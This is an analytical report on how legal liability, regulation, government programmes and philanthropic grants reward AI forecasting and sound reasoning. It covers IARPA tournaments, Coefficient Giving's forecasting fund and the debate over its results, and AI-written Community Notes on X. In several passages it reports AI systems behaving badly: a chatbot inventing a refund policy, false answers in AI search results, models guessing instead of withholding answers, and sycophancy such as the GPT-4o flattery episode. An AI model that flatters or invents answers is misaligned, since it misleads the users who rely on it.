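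In some legal cases, a company can lose money directly because its AI gave a false answer. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, which Wolf River says cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If claims of that size succeed, search companies will have a clear reason to pay for a model that withholds answers that are likely to be wrong.

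### Fines, frameworks and audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers of the most advanced AI models if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks that describe how they manage severe risks, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

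One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. In October, Sacra estimated Anthropic's revenue at $80 billion a year, which is $1 million about every seven minutes.

Such a fine may be large enough to make a large developer comply with the law, since writing a framework and reporting an incident probably cost less than $1 million, and breaking the law would also damage the developer's reputation. But the fine is too small to motivate restraint that hurts sales. If delaying a model by six weeks cost a company $460 million, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic, a $1 million fine would make almost no difference to its decision.

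Disclosure can still reward judgment indirectly. If one developer reports ten serious incidents and another with similar use reports two, customers and insurers learn something they couldn't have found out themselves. Trout and colleagues want governments to require reports of severe incidents because shared data helps every insurer, including those that contribute nothing. But a developer that looks harder for incidents will find more, so a simple count could make the more careful company look worse.

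Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Satisfying an outside auditor is harder for a company than reporting on itself. How much the audits reward judgment will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor can confirm from documents that a company has a rule about destructive commands, but has to run the agent to find out whether it looks for a backup before running such a command.

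Auditors who check once a year will also struggle to keep up with the models. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks eight times as long by the next audit. An annual audit is therefore better suited to checking how a company makes decisions, which changes more slowly.

### Governments as customers for forecasts

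In 2010 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended that intelligence agencies systematically track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. Many outsiders would have assumed the agencies already did this, according to an essay from the U.S. Naval Institute. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, then launched a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE).

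Research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for more than 200 questions chosen by the intelligence agencies. Topics included the price of oil, clashes between Chinese and Japanese forces, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. IARPA judged the teams by their Brier scores and compared them with the simple average of a control group's forecasts.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. IARPA had wanted an improvement of more than 50 per cent over the best existing methods, and the team achieved more than 70 per cent. It identified its most accurate forecasters, who became known as superforecasters, and used algorithms to combine people's forecasts and move the average closer to 0 or 100 per cent. This adjustment helps when forecasters have different evidence. For example, if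 three people start from even odds and each reaches 70 per cent using completely separate evidence, their combined evidence supports a probability of about 93 per cent, so a plain average of 70 per cent is too cautious. If all three had used the same evidence, 70 per cent would be about right.

The team's best methods were on the right side of 50 per cent for 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. This is weak evidence of calibration, because someone who gave every correct answer a probability of 51 per cent would be on the right side every time but have a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. The team's own Brier scores are stronger evidence. They show that its methods beat a simple average of other people's forecasts, but not that they beat analysts with access to secrets. The agencies also ran a prediction market for their own staff, and both that market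 and ACE were often more accurate than traditional analysis.

IARPA went on to fund other tournaments. *Collaborative Intelligence* mentions its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined human forecasters with machines. In another tournament, participants had to say what would have happened if history had gone differently. Nobody can rerun history, so the organisers used simulated games to check the answers, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. An AI agent needs similar foresight, because it has to compare what happens if it runs a command with what happens if it doesn't.

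The agencies didn't change much in response. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, found that their analysis for policymakers had changed little in decades. It said earlier attempts to make crowd forecasting permanent had failed because of bureaucratic obstacles, and contrasted these attempts with Britain's success. The National Intelligence Council was about to try again with a new pilot.

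Incentives probably explain some of this. IARPA could pay for research, but it didn't run the offices that would have had to use the results. Analysts are hard to prove wrong when they write that a coup is "unlikely", but will eventually be scored if they write "10 per cent". A policymaker can't tell from one outcome whether a forecast was good, since an event with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happens. The benefit of better forecasting appears only over many questions, and by then the policymaker may have left office.

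Some of the research survived outside government. According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, members of the winning team founded Good Judgment Inc., which sells consulting, training and access to superforecasters, and defence and intelligence organisations are among those interested in buying these services. An agency can buy a forecast from such a company without asking its own analysts to track their accuracy.

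Governments now also fund AI that reasons more reliably. IARPA's REASON programme, which began in 2023, funds software that points analysts to evidence they have missed and weaknesses in their arguments. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The programme aimed to build systems that use a mathematical model of the world to check the effects of an AI's actions and let it act only if the risk stays below an agreed limit.

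Safeguarded AI aims directly at foresight and restraint. It could suit a power grid, which engineers can describe in equations, but it would be much harder to apply to a chatbot's advice about a friendship. Its budget is also small, at less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

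## Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund and the dispute over its results

The US intelligence agencies paid for better forecasts but made little use of them. Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, tried to pay for both the forecasts and their use. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* lists the funder's two goals: more high-quality forecasts on questions that matter for high-stakes decisions, and decision-makers who take those forecasts into account. The funder cared most about catastrophic risks, including those from AI and biotechnology, where a good forecast could help millions of people who would never pay for it.

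### What the money bought

Open Philanthropy began funding forecasting projects in 2015, but for years it had no separate programme for them. Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that forecasting had become a focus area with two full-time staff, himself and Javier Prieto. He wrote that they were still uncertain which kind of project was most promising and would probably fund several. At one point in 2025, the programme had made 31 grants worth more than $44 million.

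The largest recipient was the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Philip Tetlock co-founded after leading the team that won the intelligence agencies' tournament. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists $6.3 million over three years from December 2022, to test forecasting techniques and build a platform. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists another $10.08 million over three years from February 2025, partly to study how to forecast existential risks and spot early warnings of them.

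Open Philanthropy also gave three grants totalling $11.25 million to develop Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* records a $3.4 million gift to RAND, a policy research organisation, in August 2024. RAND's president could choose how to spend the gift, and he used it for a forecasting platform for RAND staff and professional forecasters.

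Open Philanthropy made smaller grants for software and for forecasts on particular questions. It paid Sage to build tools such as Fatebook and paid Mantic to make AI models better forecasters. It also bought forecasts and a review from Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of Tetlock's winning team, and paid the Swift Centre to run workshops for British policymakers.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
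|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | $16.4 million | Research on forecasting methods and catastrophic risks |
| Metaculus | $11.25 million | Public forecasting platform |
| RAND | $3.4 million | Platform to inform RAND's research |
| Mantic | $610,000 | AI forecasting, with uses in AI governance |
| Sage | $550,000 | Forecasting software |
| Good Judgment Inc. | $456,500 | Forecasts on COVID-19 and H5N1 bird flu, and a review on power-seeking AI |
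| Swift Centre | $200,000 | Workshops for policymakers and a public report |

About half of this $33 million went to FRI's research and 45 per cent to the two platforms. Only 2 per cent went to the last two recipients, which forecast particular questions or taught officials to do so. These categories are rough, since FRI also produces forecasts. The platforms' share is probably higher than 45 per cent, because the table leaves out a grant to ARLIS, a research laboratory. Open Philanthropy used that grant to support another platform, INFER.

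The largest grants with a known year total $6.3 million in 2022, $3 million in 2023, $6.15 million in 2024 and $10.08 million in 2025. A comment on Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2025, $15.9 million. The comment was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The figure is plausible, because FRI's award would make up 63 per cent of it and leave $5.8 million for everyone else. But FRI's award has to last three years, and spreading it evenly would reduce the $15.9 million to about $9.2 million.

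Most of the programme's money supported human forecasters. The grants that clearly paid to build or test AI forecasters total about $1.2 million. Mantic received $610,000. Open Philanthropy gave $532,400 for Metaculus tournaments that pitted language models against people and $100,000 for a benchmark by FRI and an academic laboratory, both from its budget for AI risks.

### A call for proposals on AI

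Coefficient Giving announced a *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning in a December 2025 newsletter. It planned to spend $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. At $500,000 each, that would have paid for 16 to 20 projects. The budget was tiny by AI companies' standards, since Anthropic spent $10 million on computing and infrastructure about every five hours in the first half of 2026.

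For the forecasting half, Coefficient Giving wanted AI that could do judgmental forecasting, which means estimating the chance of events, such as a nuclear war, that have too few past cases to calculate from. It wanted the forecasts to be relevant as well as accurate. Learning that a candidate's chance of winning an election has risen from 45 to 60 per cent doesn't help most people decide what to do, but a forecast of how far emissions would fall under a particular carbon tax could help a government decide whether to introduce it. Coefficient Giving was therefore also interested in tools that break a vague question into measurable parts, build explicit models, or explain the reasoning behind a probability.

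Coefficient Giving planned to judge each proposal on how likely it was to succeed and how much it could improve high-stakes decisions. To show that their project was likely to succeed, applicants could provide a realistic budget, relevant experience, or evidence that a similar method had worked before. To show its potential to improve decisions, they could explain how it would improve forecasts or reasoning, how it differed from existing work, why decision-makers wanted it, and how it might reduce catastrophic risks. Companies and individuals had to meet a higher standard than nonprofits.

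Coefficient Giving told applicants that they didn't need to meet every criterion, and that the last two, demand and catastrophic risk, were the least essential. That was reasonable for early research, since people don't ask for tools they can't imagine. But even a very accurate forecasting tool can have no effect on decisions if no decision-maker wants it, as the intelligence agencies had already found.

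### Errors that don't hurt sales

The sound-reasoning half of the call depends on a prediction about what AI companies will neglect. Tereick and Prieto, who wrote most of the call with substantial input from Lukas Finnveden, expect companies to concentrate on tasks that are easy to measure and clearly worth money. Coefficient Giving expected gross errors to become rarer by default, because a lawyer who gets an invented court case from an AI research assistant will complain or cancel, which gives the company a reason to fix the problem. It also expected many subtler errors and biases to survive, because they make a model's reasoning less reliable without making the model harder to sell.

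Suppose a flood barrier costs $52 million and would prevent $100 million of damage, so it is worth building if the chance of a flood is above 52 per cent. The true chance is 55 per cent. One official asks a model how likely the town is to flood and gets 60 per cent. Another asks the same model how likely the town is to stay dry and gets 50 per cent. The first official would build the barrier, but the second would not, at an expected loss of $3 million. Yet each answer's Brier score would be only 0.0025 worse on average than that of a 55 per cent forecast. Neither official would notice anything wrong, so the model's developer would lose no sales.

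One test Coefficient Giving hoped to fund can find this kind of error by asking a model the same question in several ways. Another checks a model's explanations. If a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason, an evaluator can double the income and ask again. If the model still rejects the application, low income probably wasn't the whole reason.

Tereick and Prieto considered sycophancy an especially clear case, because mild flattery often makes users happier, which gives companies a reason to keep it. The GPT-4o episode fits this well, since OpenAI withdrew an update only when the flattery was blatant.

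Their expectation that companies will fix gross errors has held up less well. When it can't answer correctly, OpenAI's latest flagship model guesses more often than its predecessor, while one of Google's models rarely guesses. Both companies could reduce false answers, but they apparently face different pressures or have made different choices. The commercial incentive to fix an error seems to depend on whether buyers notice it before paying, and a large error in an obscure fact can be as hard to notice as a subtle bias. A philanthropist who relied on the market to fix every gross error would probably be relying on it too much.

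Coefficient Giving hoped that published evaluations would start a "race to the top", so it preferred projects that would post results on a public website and add new models as they came out. This is a sensible answer to Akerlof's problem of hidden quality, and it should work best where customers want what the test measures. A government department, for example, would presumably prefer a model whose forecasts don't depend on how a question is worded. But someone who enjoys flattery might use a sycophancy ranking to choose the most sycophantic model. In that case, discouraging sycophancy would depend on employers, journalists or developers' embarrassment at a poor ranking.

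### The fund closes

Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer projects than originally announced. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

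Neither notice gives a reason for the closure or the number of proposals funded. The closure therefore isn't evidence that Coefficient Giving thought forecasting had failed or found problems with the proposals. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) told readers of his forecasting newsletter that a grant connected with the newsletter would not be renewed, so the change affected existing work as well as new applicants.

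Forecasting proposals used to compete mainly with each other. Now that forecasting has moved into other funds, a $1 million forecasting tournament proposed to a fund for AI competes with $1 million of other AI work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. A commenter on the forum thought this would make the remaining forecasting grants more useful. Abramovitch was glad that the fund closed but doubted that Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants would fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027.

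### Abramovitch's case for stopping

In spring 2026, Marcus Abramovitch argued that donors in the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. He was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction platform, for about a year, and has won tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, where people bet real money. As he points out, he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

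He estimates that these donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, enough that they should be able to name important decisions it has improved, but he can't find any. He can point to results from other causes the same movement supports: hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity, and laws on AI that have passed or nearly passed. He suspects that forecasting keeps getting money because it has become part of the movement's culture, an enjoyable game that lets people feel they are improving the world's knowledge when they move a prediction market from 57 to 53 per cent.

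His total is hard to confirm. Open Philanthropy's $44 million is less than half of it, so other donors and investors would have to account for most of the rest. Another commenter estimated that forecasting within AI and long-term causes received perhaps $10 million a year, and reached that figure only by including work such as *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and METR, which evaluates AI models. Some of Abramovitch's figures for single organisations were also too high. He wrote that the Swift Centre had received millions, and promised a correction after one of its staff objected. Good Judgment Inc.'s three grants total less than half a million dollars, although Tetlock's original project had received government money. Abramovitch was right that Metaculus had been getting millions a year.

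These errors don't weaken his main argument much, because $44 million is also enough to expect some results. He accepts that a funder may back long shots in the hope that one big success will make up for the failures, but he says the funder has to stop if that success doesn't come.

How soon a funder should stop depends on how likely it is to see a success when one occurs. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that forecasting is a productive field, in which each grant has a 10 per cent chance of clearly improving an important decision, and a 50 per cent chance that no grant can improve one. If it makes 31 grants and sees no success, the chance that the field is productive falls to about 4 per cent. But if confidentiality hides four out of five successes, the chance falls only to about 35 per cent. Most of the dispute between Abramovitch and his critics is about which of these situations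 donors are in.

Abramovitch also argues that if forecasts were valuable, donors would mostly pay teams of forecasters or subsidise markets on important questions, whereas they have paid for platforms and tools. The grants in the table broadly support this description. His inference that forecasts are not valuable is weaker, because a platform is expensive to build but many people forecast on it for free, so even a very useful forecast might cost a donor little.

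However, unpaid forecasters don't always answer the questions where they are needed. One Metaculus user who posted questions to get answers usually received too few forecasts to learn from. Paying people to answer those questions would have helped more than another platform. The Swift Centre's representative agreed that platforms and research had received too much money, and suggested spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to keep sites like Metaculus running. The Swift Centre sells applied forecasting, so it would benefit if donors moved their money to that kind of work.

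### Rosenberg's reply

Josh Rosenberg, who runs FRI and co-founded it with Tetlock, wrote the longest defence. He disclosed his stake in the argument, since FRI received the largest share of the fund's money. He shares many of Abramovitch's concerns and admits that the field has had far less influence than he had hoped, but he is more optimistic than Abramovitch about its record and its future.

Rosenberg's most important claim is that FRI has informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British government agencies. Outsiders can't check this because he can't publish most of the details. Secrecy is normal in this kind of work and shouldn't count against him, but the claim is weak evidence because an organisation with no influence could say the same thing. An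 evaluator could test it without revealing any secrets by asking the people who wrote AI companies' published safety policies which thresholds or safeguards would have been different without FRI's forecasts.

Rosenberg's clearest public example concerns Open Philanthropy itself. In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and experienced forecasters about threats to humanity. The participants predicted that AI models would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. The tournament also found that progress on these benchmarks wouldn't settle the disagreement between people worried about AI and people who weren't. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better benchmarks, and Rosenberg says FRI was told that the tournament had played a role. Open Philanthropy also cited the tournament when it publicly explained the call.

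This is a real decision with a published link to a forecast, which is more than Abramovitch thought anyone could offer. But it is weak evidence that forecasts influence powerful institutions, because the decision-maker was FRI's own funder and already believed in forecasting. It might have issued the call anyway, since AI researchers could see that models were becoming too capable for existing tests. FRI and Metaculus later received $632,400 between them through the same call. None of this makes the decision a bad one, but it doesn't show that forecasts can persuade a sceptical minister.

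Rosenberg also lists citations in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, RAND reports and major newspapers, along with presentations to bodies such as the US Congressional Budget Office. He says FRI's benchmark of AI forecasters interested senior US security officials. Anyone can verify the citations, which are good evidence that people read FRI's work but don't show that anyone acted differently after reading it.

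He concedes that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated progress in AI. A government that relied on their forecasts would have prepared too late. He thinks documenting these underestimates is useful because it will help people work out whom to trust. FRI now runs a long-term panel partly to identify the people who forecast AI best. That is a fair defence of the research, but a weaker defence of any advice FRI gave in the meantime, unless that advice concerned questions on which the forecasters did better.

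### What to compare it with

Rosenberg thinks Abramovitch chose the wrong comparison. He sees FRI as the same kind of organisation as a think tank or Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, and nobody can count the lives those save. He also argues that when governments and philanthropists are spending billions on AI policy, it makes sense to spend a very small part of that on finding out whose views are accurate.

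He is right that a funder which only paid for countable results would fund malaria nets but no research. But he says that most evaluations of think tanks have disappointed him. If nobody knows how much think tanks achieve, a forecasting organisation can't show it is worth its cost by resembling one.

The most useful comparison is with whatever else the same money would have funded. For most of the fund's grants, that was probably other work on catastrophic risks, as one of Abramovitch's critics pointed out. Forecasting grants now come from funds such as Navigating Transformative AI, so the alternative is other work on AI. Abramovitch's comparisons with hens and malaria nets matter only to a donor willing to move money between causes.

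### Forecasts that changed a decision

Other people in the discussion gave examples that don't depend on FRI. The Swift Centre earns most of its income from organisations that pay for forecasts to inform their own decisions. It says it has worked with leading AI companies and is advising a British minister's team on a central policy. Clients spending their own money are better evidence of demand than a grant from a funder that already believes in forecasting, though these clients may be buying support for decisions they have already made.

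One commenter credited research on cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, with redirecting millions of dollars. The researchers had concluded that the meat would be harder to produce than many people expected, so donors could put more into alternatives such as campaigns against cages. Another commenter, who had helped to organise a review of related work, wasn't sure that the research had moved opinion in the right direction. If it moved opinion in the wrong direction, the forecast made donors' decisions worse.

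The most convincing example comes from an economist who works with data from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results. The economist uses such forecasts to decide how large an experiment should be. Suppose a researcher is testing whether a tutoring programme raises exam scores and expects a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment needs about 790 pupils to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain. If the true gain is 0.1, it needs about 3,140, and an experiment with 790 would miss the effect about seven times in ten. With a good forecast of the gain, the researcher can decide whether to recruit more pupils or drop the study before wasting money on it.

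The same economist disputed Abramovitch's suggestion that people could just ask three smart friends. In the economist's data, averaging several people's forecasts reduces the mean squared error by about 60 per cent, and further adjustments remove about 60 per cent of what is left, leaving about 16 per cent of the original error. Even five forecasts bring much of the benefit of averaging. People know how to combine a few friends' opinions well because somebody funded research on forecasting, which is an argument for grants like FRI's.

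More precise forecasts may not be much more useful, though. A researcher at Founders Pledge, which has also funded forecasting, knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65 per cent than on one of 63 per cent. When this researcher investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone interviewed saw the probabilities as a by-product of more valuable work, such as choosing useful questions and finding out exactly where colleagues disagreed. If they are right, Brier scores don't measure the main benefit of such a grant.

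Sempere sees forecasting's weak connection to decisions as one of the biggest problems it has had. An investor who thinks a company will succeed can act on that forecast by buying its shares, but someone who forecasts a war on a public website still has to find an official who will use the forecast.

### Measuring the value of a forecast

A forecast is worth something only if it changes what somebody does. If officials think the chance of a flood is 40 per cent, they won't build a $52 million barrier to prevent $100 million of damage. A well-calibrated forecast of 60 per cent would persuade them to build it, for an expected gain of 0.6 × $100 million − $52 million, or $8 million. A forecast of 50 per cent would be worth nothing, however accurate, because they still wouldn't build. A forecast of 60 per cent would also be worth nothing if they ignored it or had already planned to build.

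If each such decision is worth $8 million, a programme that cost $44 million would need six of them to break even, and more if the money could have done better elsewhere. That isn't many for a programme aimed at catastrophes, where a single decision could be worth far more. If FRI changed six decisions like this one, the whole fund was probably a reasonable use of the money. A bare claim of influence isn't enough to establish that, because any forecasts that officials merely found interesting produced no return.

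An evaluator could ask decision-makers to write down what they intend to do, show forecasts to a randomly chosen half of them, and compare how many in each half change their plans. The economist who uses forecasts to plan experiments is preparing a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. If 5 per cent of decisions would change on a second look without forecasts and 15 per cent with them, such a trial would need about 140 decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to track how the decisions turn out, because a changed decision can be worse than the original.

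Coefficient Giving is unusually well placed to run such a trial on its own decisions. Its grantmakers already make predictions about the grants they approve, and Tereick mentions a 2022 report by Prieto on how accurate those predictions were. Longterm Wiki lists more than 2,600 Coefficient Giving grants, so a trial of 280 decisions would be manageable. A national security council makes too few comparable decisions for a randomised trial, so an independent evaluator with access to confidential records would have to compare what officials planned before seeing a forecast with what they did afterwards, and ask them why they changed their minds.

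## Fellowships, prizes and nonprofit tool builders

Coefficient Giving spent most of its forecasting money on a research institute and two platforms. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a nonprofit that helps start new organisations, instead paid individuals to build new tools. In the summer of 2025 it ran a 12-week fellowship with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. It reportedly took 30 fellows, so the stipends would total $750,000 to $1.5 million.

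The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) created its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* because it feared that leaders would misread a fast-changing situation or fail to coordinate, and thought AI tools could help them avoid catastrophic mistakes. Fellows would plan and build pilot projects, then present them to potential funders, including FLF. Some might receive longer support or help launching an organisation.

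*Hackathon categories*, an undated list of ideas to which Ben Goldhaber, formerly of FLF, contributed, describes such tools. One would interview two people who disagree, guess at the underlying cause, and check the guess with each of them. Another would write fact-checks for any sentence on the web, much like Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter). One FLF-funded project did something similar on X itself.

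### How an AI note reaches readers

Volunteers on Community Notes write short corrections with sources, and other volunteers rate them. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young describes a bot that wrote the first AI-generated note that raters approved. FLF and, separately, the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn funded the work, and Young doubts that the team would have done it without the money.

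The bot starts with posts where enough users have requested a note. Perplexity, an AI search service, gathers and summarises evidence, and Claude Sonnet 4 drafts a note or reports that the post doesn't need one. The bot then opens the link in the draft and checks that the page supports the note, because language models often make up web addresses. Finally, Claude rejects the draft if the post is rhetorical or sarcastic, the correction is minor, or the note only claims that something did not happen.

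That last filter is a modest form of calibration, because a handful of search results can show that an event happened but not that it didn't. Young's instructions to the model use the example of a 2025 rumour that President Trump had died. A good note reports that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August, according to Reuters, and links to the report, rather than calling the rumour false. Young found this restraint hard to teach, since the bot kept denying things on very little evidence.

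People's ratings still decide which notes appear, but X adjusts for each rater's viewpoint and generosity. In simplified form, its algorithm models each rating as *m* + *u* + *h* + *v* × *w*, where *m* is the average rating, *u* is the rater's generosity, *h* is the note's helpfulness, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *w* is the note's slant. It estimates viewpoints from past ratings. X shows a note to everyone if *h* is high enough.

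Suppose *m* is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either −1 or 1. Ninety raters on one side rate a note 1, and ten on the other side rate it 0. The average rating is 0.9, but slant explains all the disagreement, so *h* is 0 and the note stays hidden. If all 100 raters had rated the note 0.9, *h* would be 0.4.

X also limits how many notes a bot can publish. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system for X, describe the limit in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). It depends on the bot's hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the number that had a fair chance of a verdict. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500.

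This rewards a bot for withholding notes it is unsure of. Suppose its last 100 notes include 12 helpful ones and 2 unhelpful ones, for a hit rate of 10 per cent. If it had withheld the 50 it was least sure of, including one helpful note and both unhelpful ones, its hit rate would be 11 out of 50, or 22 per cent. It could then publish ten times as many notes.

### Whether the notes are any good

Young counted more than 700,000 views of the bot's notes in three weeks. If the work had cost one full $50,000 stipend, each view would have cost about 7 cents. Views don't show whether the notes changed anyone's mind, but Miller and colleagues cite a study of Community Notes in general in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared.

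The best test of AI notes is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), in which two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran their own bot on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, but right-leaning raters scored the two groups almost the same.

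X nevertheless displayed 13 per cent of the bot's notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. The bot received posts only after enough users had flagged them, so its notes usually arrived later. They collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

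*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, reports a result that seems to conflict with theirs. Over seven months, X displayed 18.0 per cent of all AI notes and 8.9 per cent of all human ones. This is weak evidence that AI notes are better, because people often write about obscure posts that few raters see, while AI writers work from posts on which users want a note. Among notes that received a verdict, raters approved 88.8 per cent of AI notes and 68.5 per cent of human ones. That comparison is fairer, though the notes were still on different posts. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary.

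Approval also differs from accuracy. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed it, and both people and bots wrote notes, but no note won enough agreement to appear. A developer who wants to protect a bot's hit rate has reason to keep it away from such subjects, which may be the ones where a correction matters most.

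### X takes over

In May 2026 eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of the Community Notes people saw on X, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Indicator thought that hobbyists and researchers ran them, but by October it was clear that X itself ran most of the successful bots. DiResta and two colleagues reported in *Briefing* (2026) that six of X's accounts had written more than 90 per cent of AI notes in September, and 55 per cent of all notes rated helpful.

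X's writer has to pass the same entry test and obey the same limits as anyone else's, but outsiders have higher costs because they have to pay to search posts on X or to use Grok, X's own AI model. DiResta's bot also can't read many official election websites, because the sites block automated visitors. In June, X's accounts produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were rated helpful, or one for every 66 drafts. If each draft cost 10 cents, that month's drafts would cost $24,000, nearly as much as FLF's smallest stipend.

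Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with raising the number of helpful notes per day by 86 per cent in about a year. For every 100 helpful notes before, there were 186 by September 2026. If X's accounts wrote 55 per cent of those, or about 102, people and outside bots wrote only 84. People must therefore have written at least 16 per cent fewer helpful notes than before the bots arrived.

Some volunteers may have stopped because a bot had already done the job, and others may have left for different reasons. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* cites research showing that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all declined in the three months after users became able to ask Grok about a post. The total supply of corrections still grew. X now pays for most of the writing, while volunteers still do all the rating.

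FLF deserves only a little of the credit. X began opening Community Notes to AI writers in July 2025, the month the fellowship started, so bots would have appeared without the fellowship. The grant paid for an early working example, which X's engineers credited publicly, and they cite Young's post in their paper. They count 19 AI accounts that are still active but don't say who funded them, so it is unclear whether Young's bot is among them.

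Young's project is at least partly traceable because X publishes its notes and ratings. A tool that helps two people find the source of a disagreement leaves no such record. There seem to be no published figures on which of the other fellows' projects still run, who uses them or who pays. FLF could collect these figures for $15,000, or 1 to 2 per cent of the stipends, if it cost $500 to contact each of 30 fellows and a few of their users a year later.

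### Elicit finds customers

Elicit, an AI research assistant, has found people to pay for it. It grew out of Ought, a nonprofit that Andreas Stuhlmüller founded to make machine learning useful for careful, open-ended reasoning. Ought's early experiments split a hard question into small pieces and gave each piece to a person who could see little of the rest. If this worked, AI models could take over the pieces and people could check each step instead of trusting the final answer. Open Philanthropy gave Ought about $3 million between 2018 and 2020.

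The first version of Elicit, in 2020, helped people express their beliefs about the future as probabilities. Ought then rebuilt it around language models as a tool for reviewing scientific papers. Elicit finds studies relevant to a user's question and fills in a table with details such as each study's sample size and main result. In September 2023, Elicit left Ought and became a public benefit corporation, with $9 million from investors. It raised another $22 million in February 2025, bringing the total from investors to $31 million, about ten times what Open Philanthropy had given Ought.

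Elicit sells subscriptions to researchers in universities and in industry, including drug companies. If a team has to screen 5,000 abstracts at a minute each, the work takes 83 hours and costs about $4,200 at $50 an hour. A tool that halves the time would save about $2,100, so the team should be willing to pay $50 a month for it.

Customers can also check this kind of work in about a minute by comparing a cell in the table with the paper, whereas nobody can check a probability for the 2040s that quickly. This difference, along with the arrival of models that could read papers, probably explains much of the change in the product. Elicit still meets part of Ought's original aim, because users can inspect the steps behind an answer. The commercial product is less suited to questions that no body of research addresses, such as what a government should do about a new danger, and help with those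 questions was closer to what a donor worried about AI would have wanted.

Subscriptions show that researchers find Elicit useful, but not that its users reach better conclusions, since a team could save 40 hours and still miss an important study. A fair test would give the same question to teams with and without the tool, then compare their answers with a thorough review that none of the teams had seen.

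### Tools without an obvious buyer

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, gives smaller grants. Its call for proposals on automating research and forecasting lists total funding of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, with typical grants ranging from $10,000 to more than $300,000. At an average of $100,000, that would be about 50 grants a year. Foresight pays for some larger projects in instalments that depend on progress.

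One grant went to Benjamin Wilson at Metaculus for an open-source forecasting bot, and another to Lovkush Agarwal at the University of Cambridge. According to the Foresight Institute, Agarwal's project set out to automate at least one part of AI safety research, such as refining ideas or writing code, and to study what stops safety researchers from using AI. It is harder to measure whether an AI research assistant has led anyone to a better experiment than to measure a forecasting bot's accuracy, which can be done in tournaments. Foresight's descriptions of the two projects don't report results.

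Foresight favours open-source work because it wants many people to have access to the tools. Open source makes sense for a public good, but it also makes the tools harder to sell. A successful grantee may therefore have thousands of users but no income when the grant ends.

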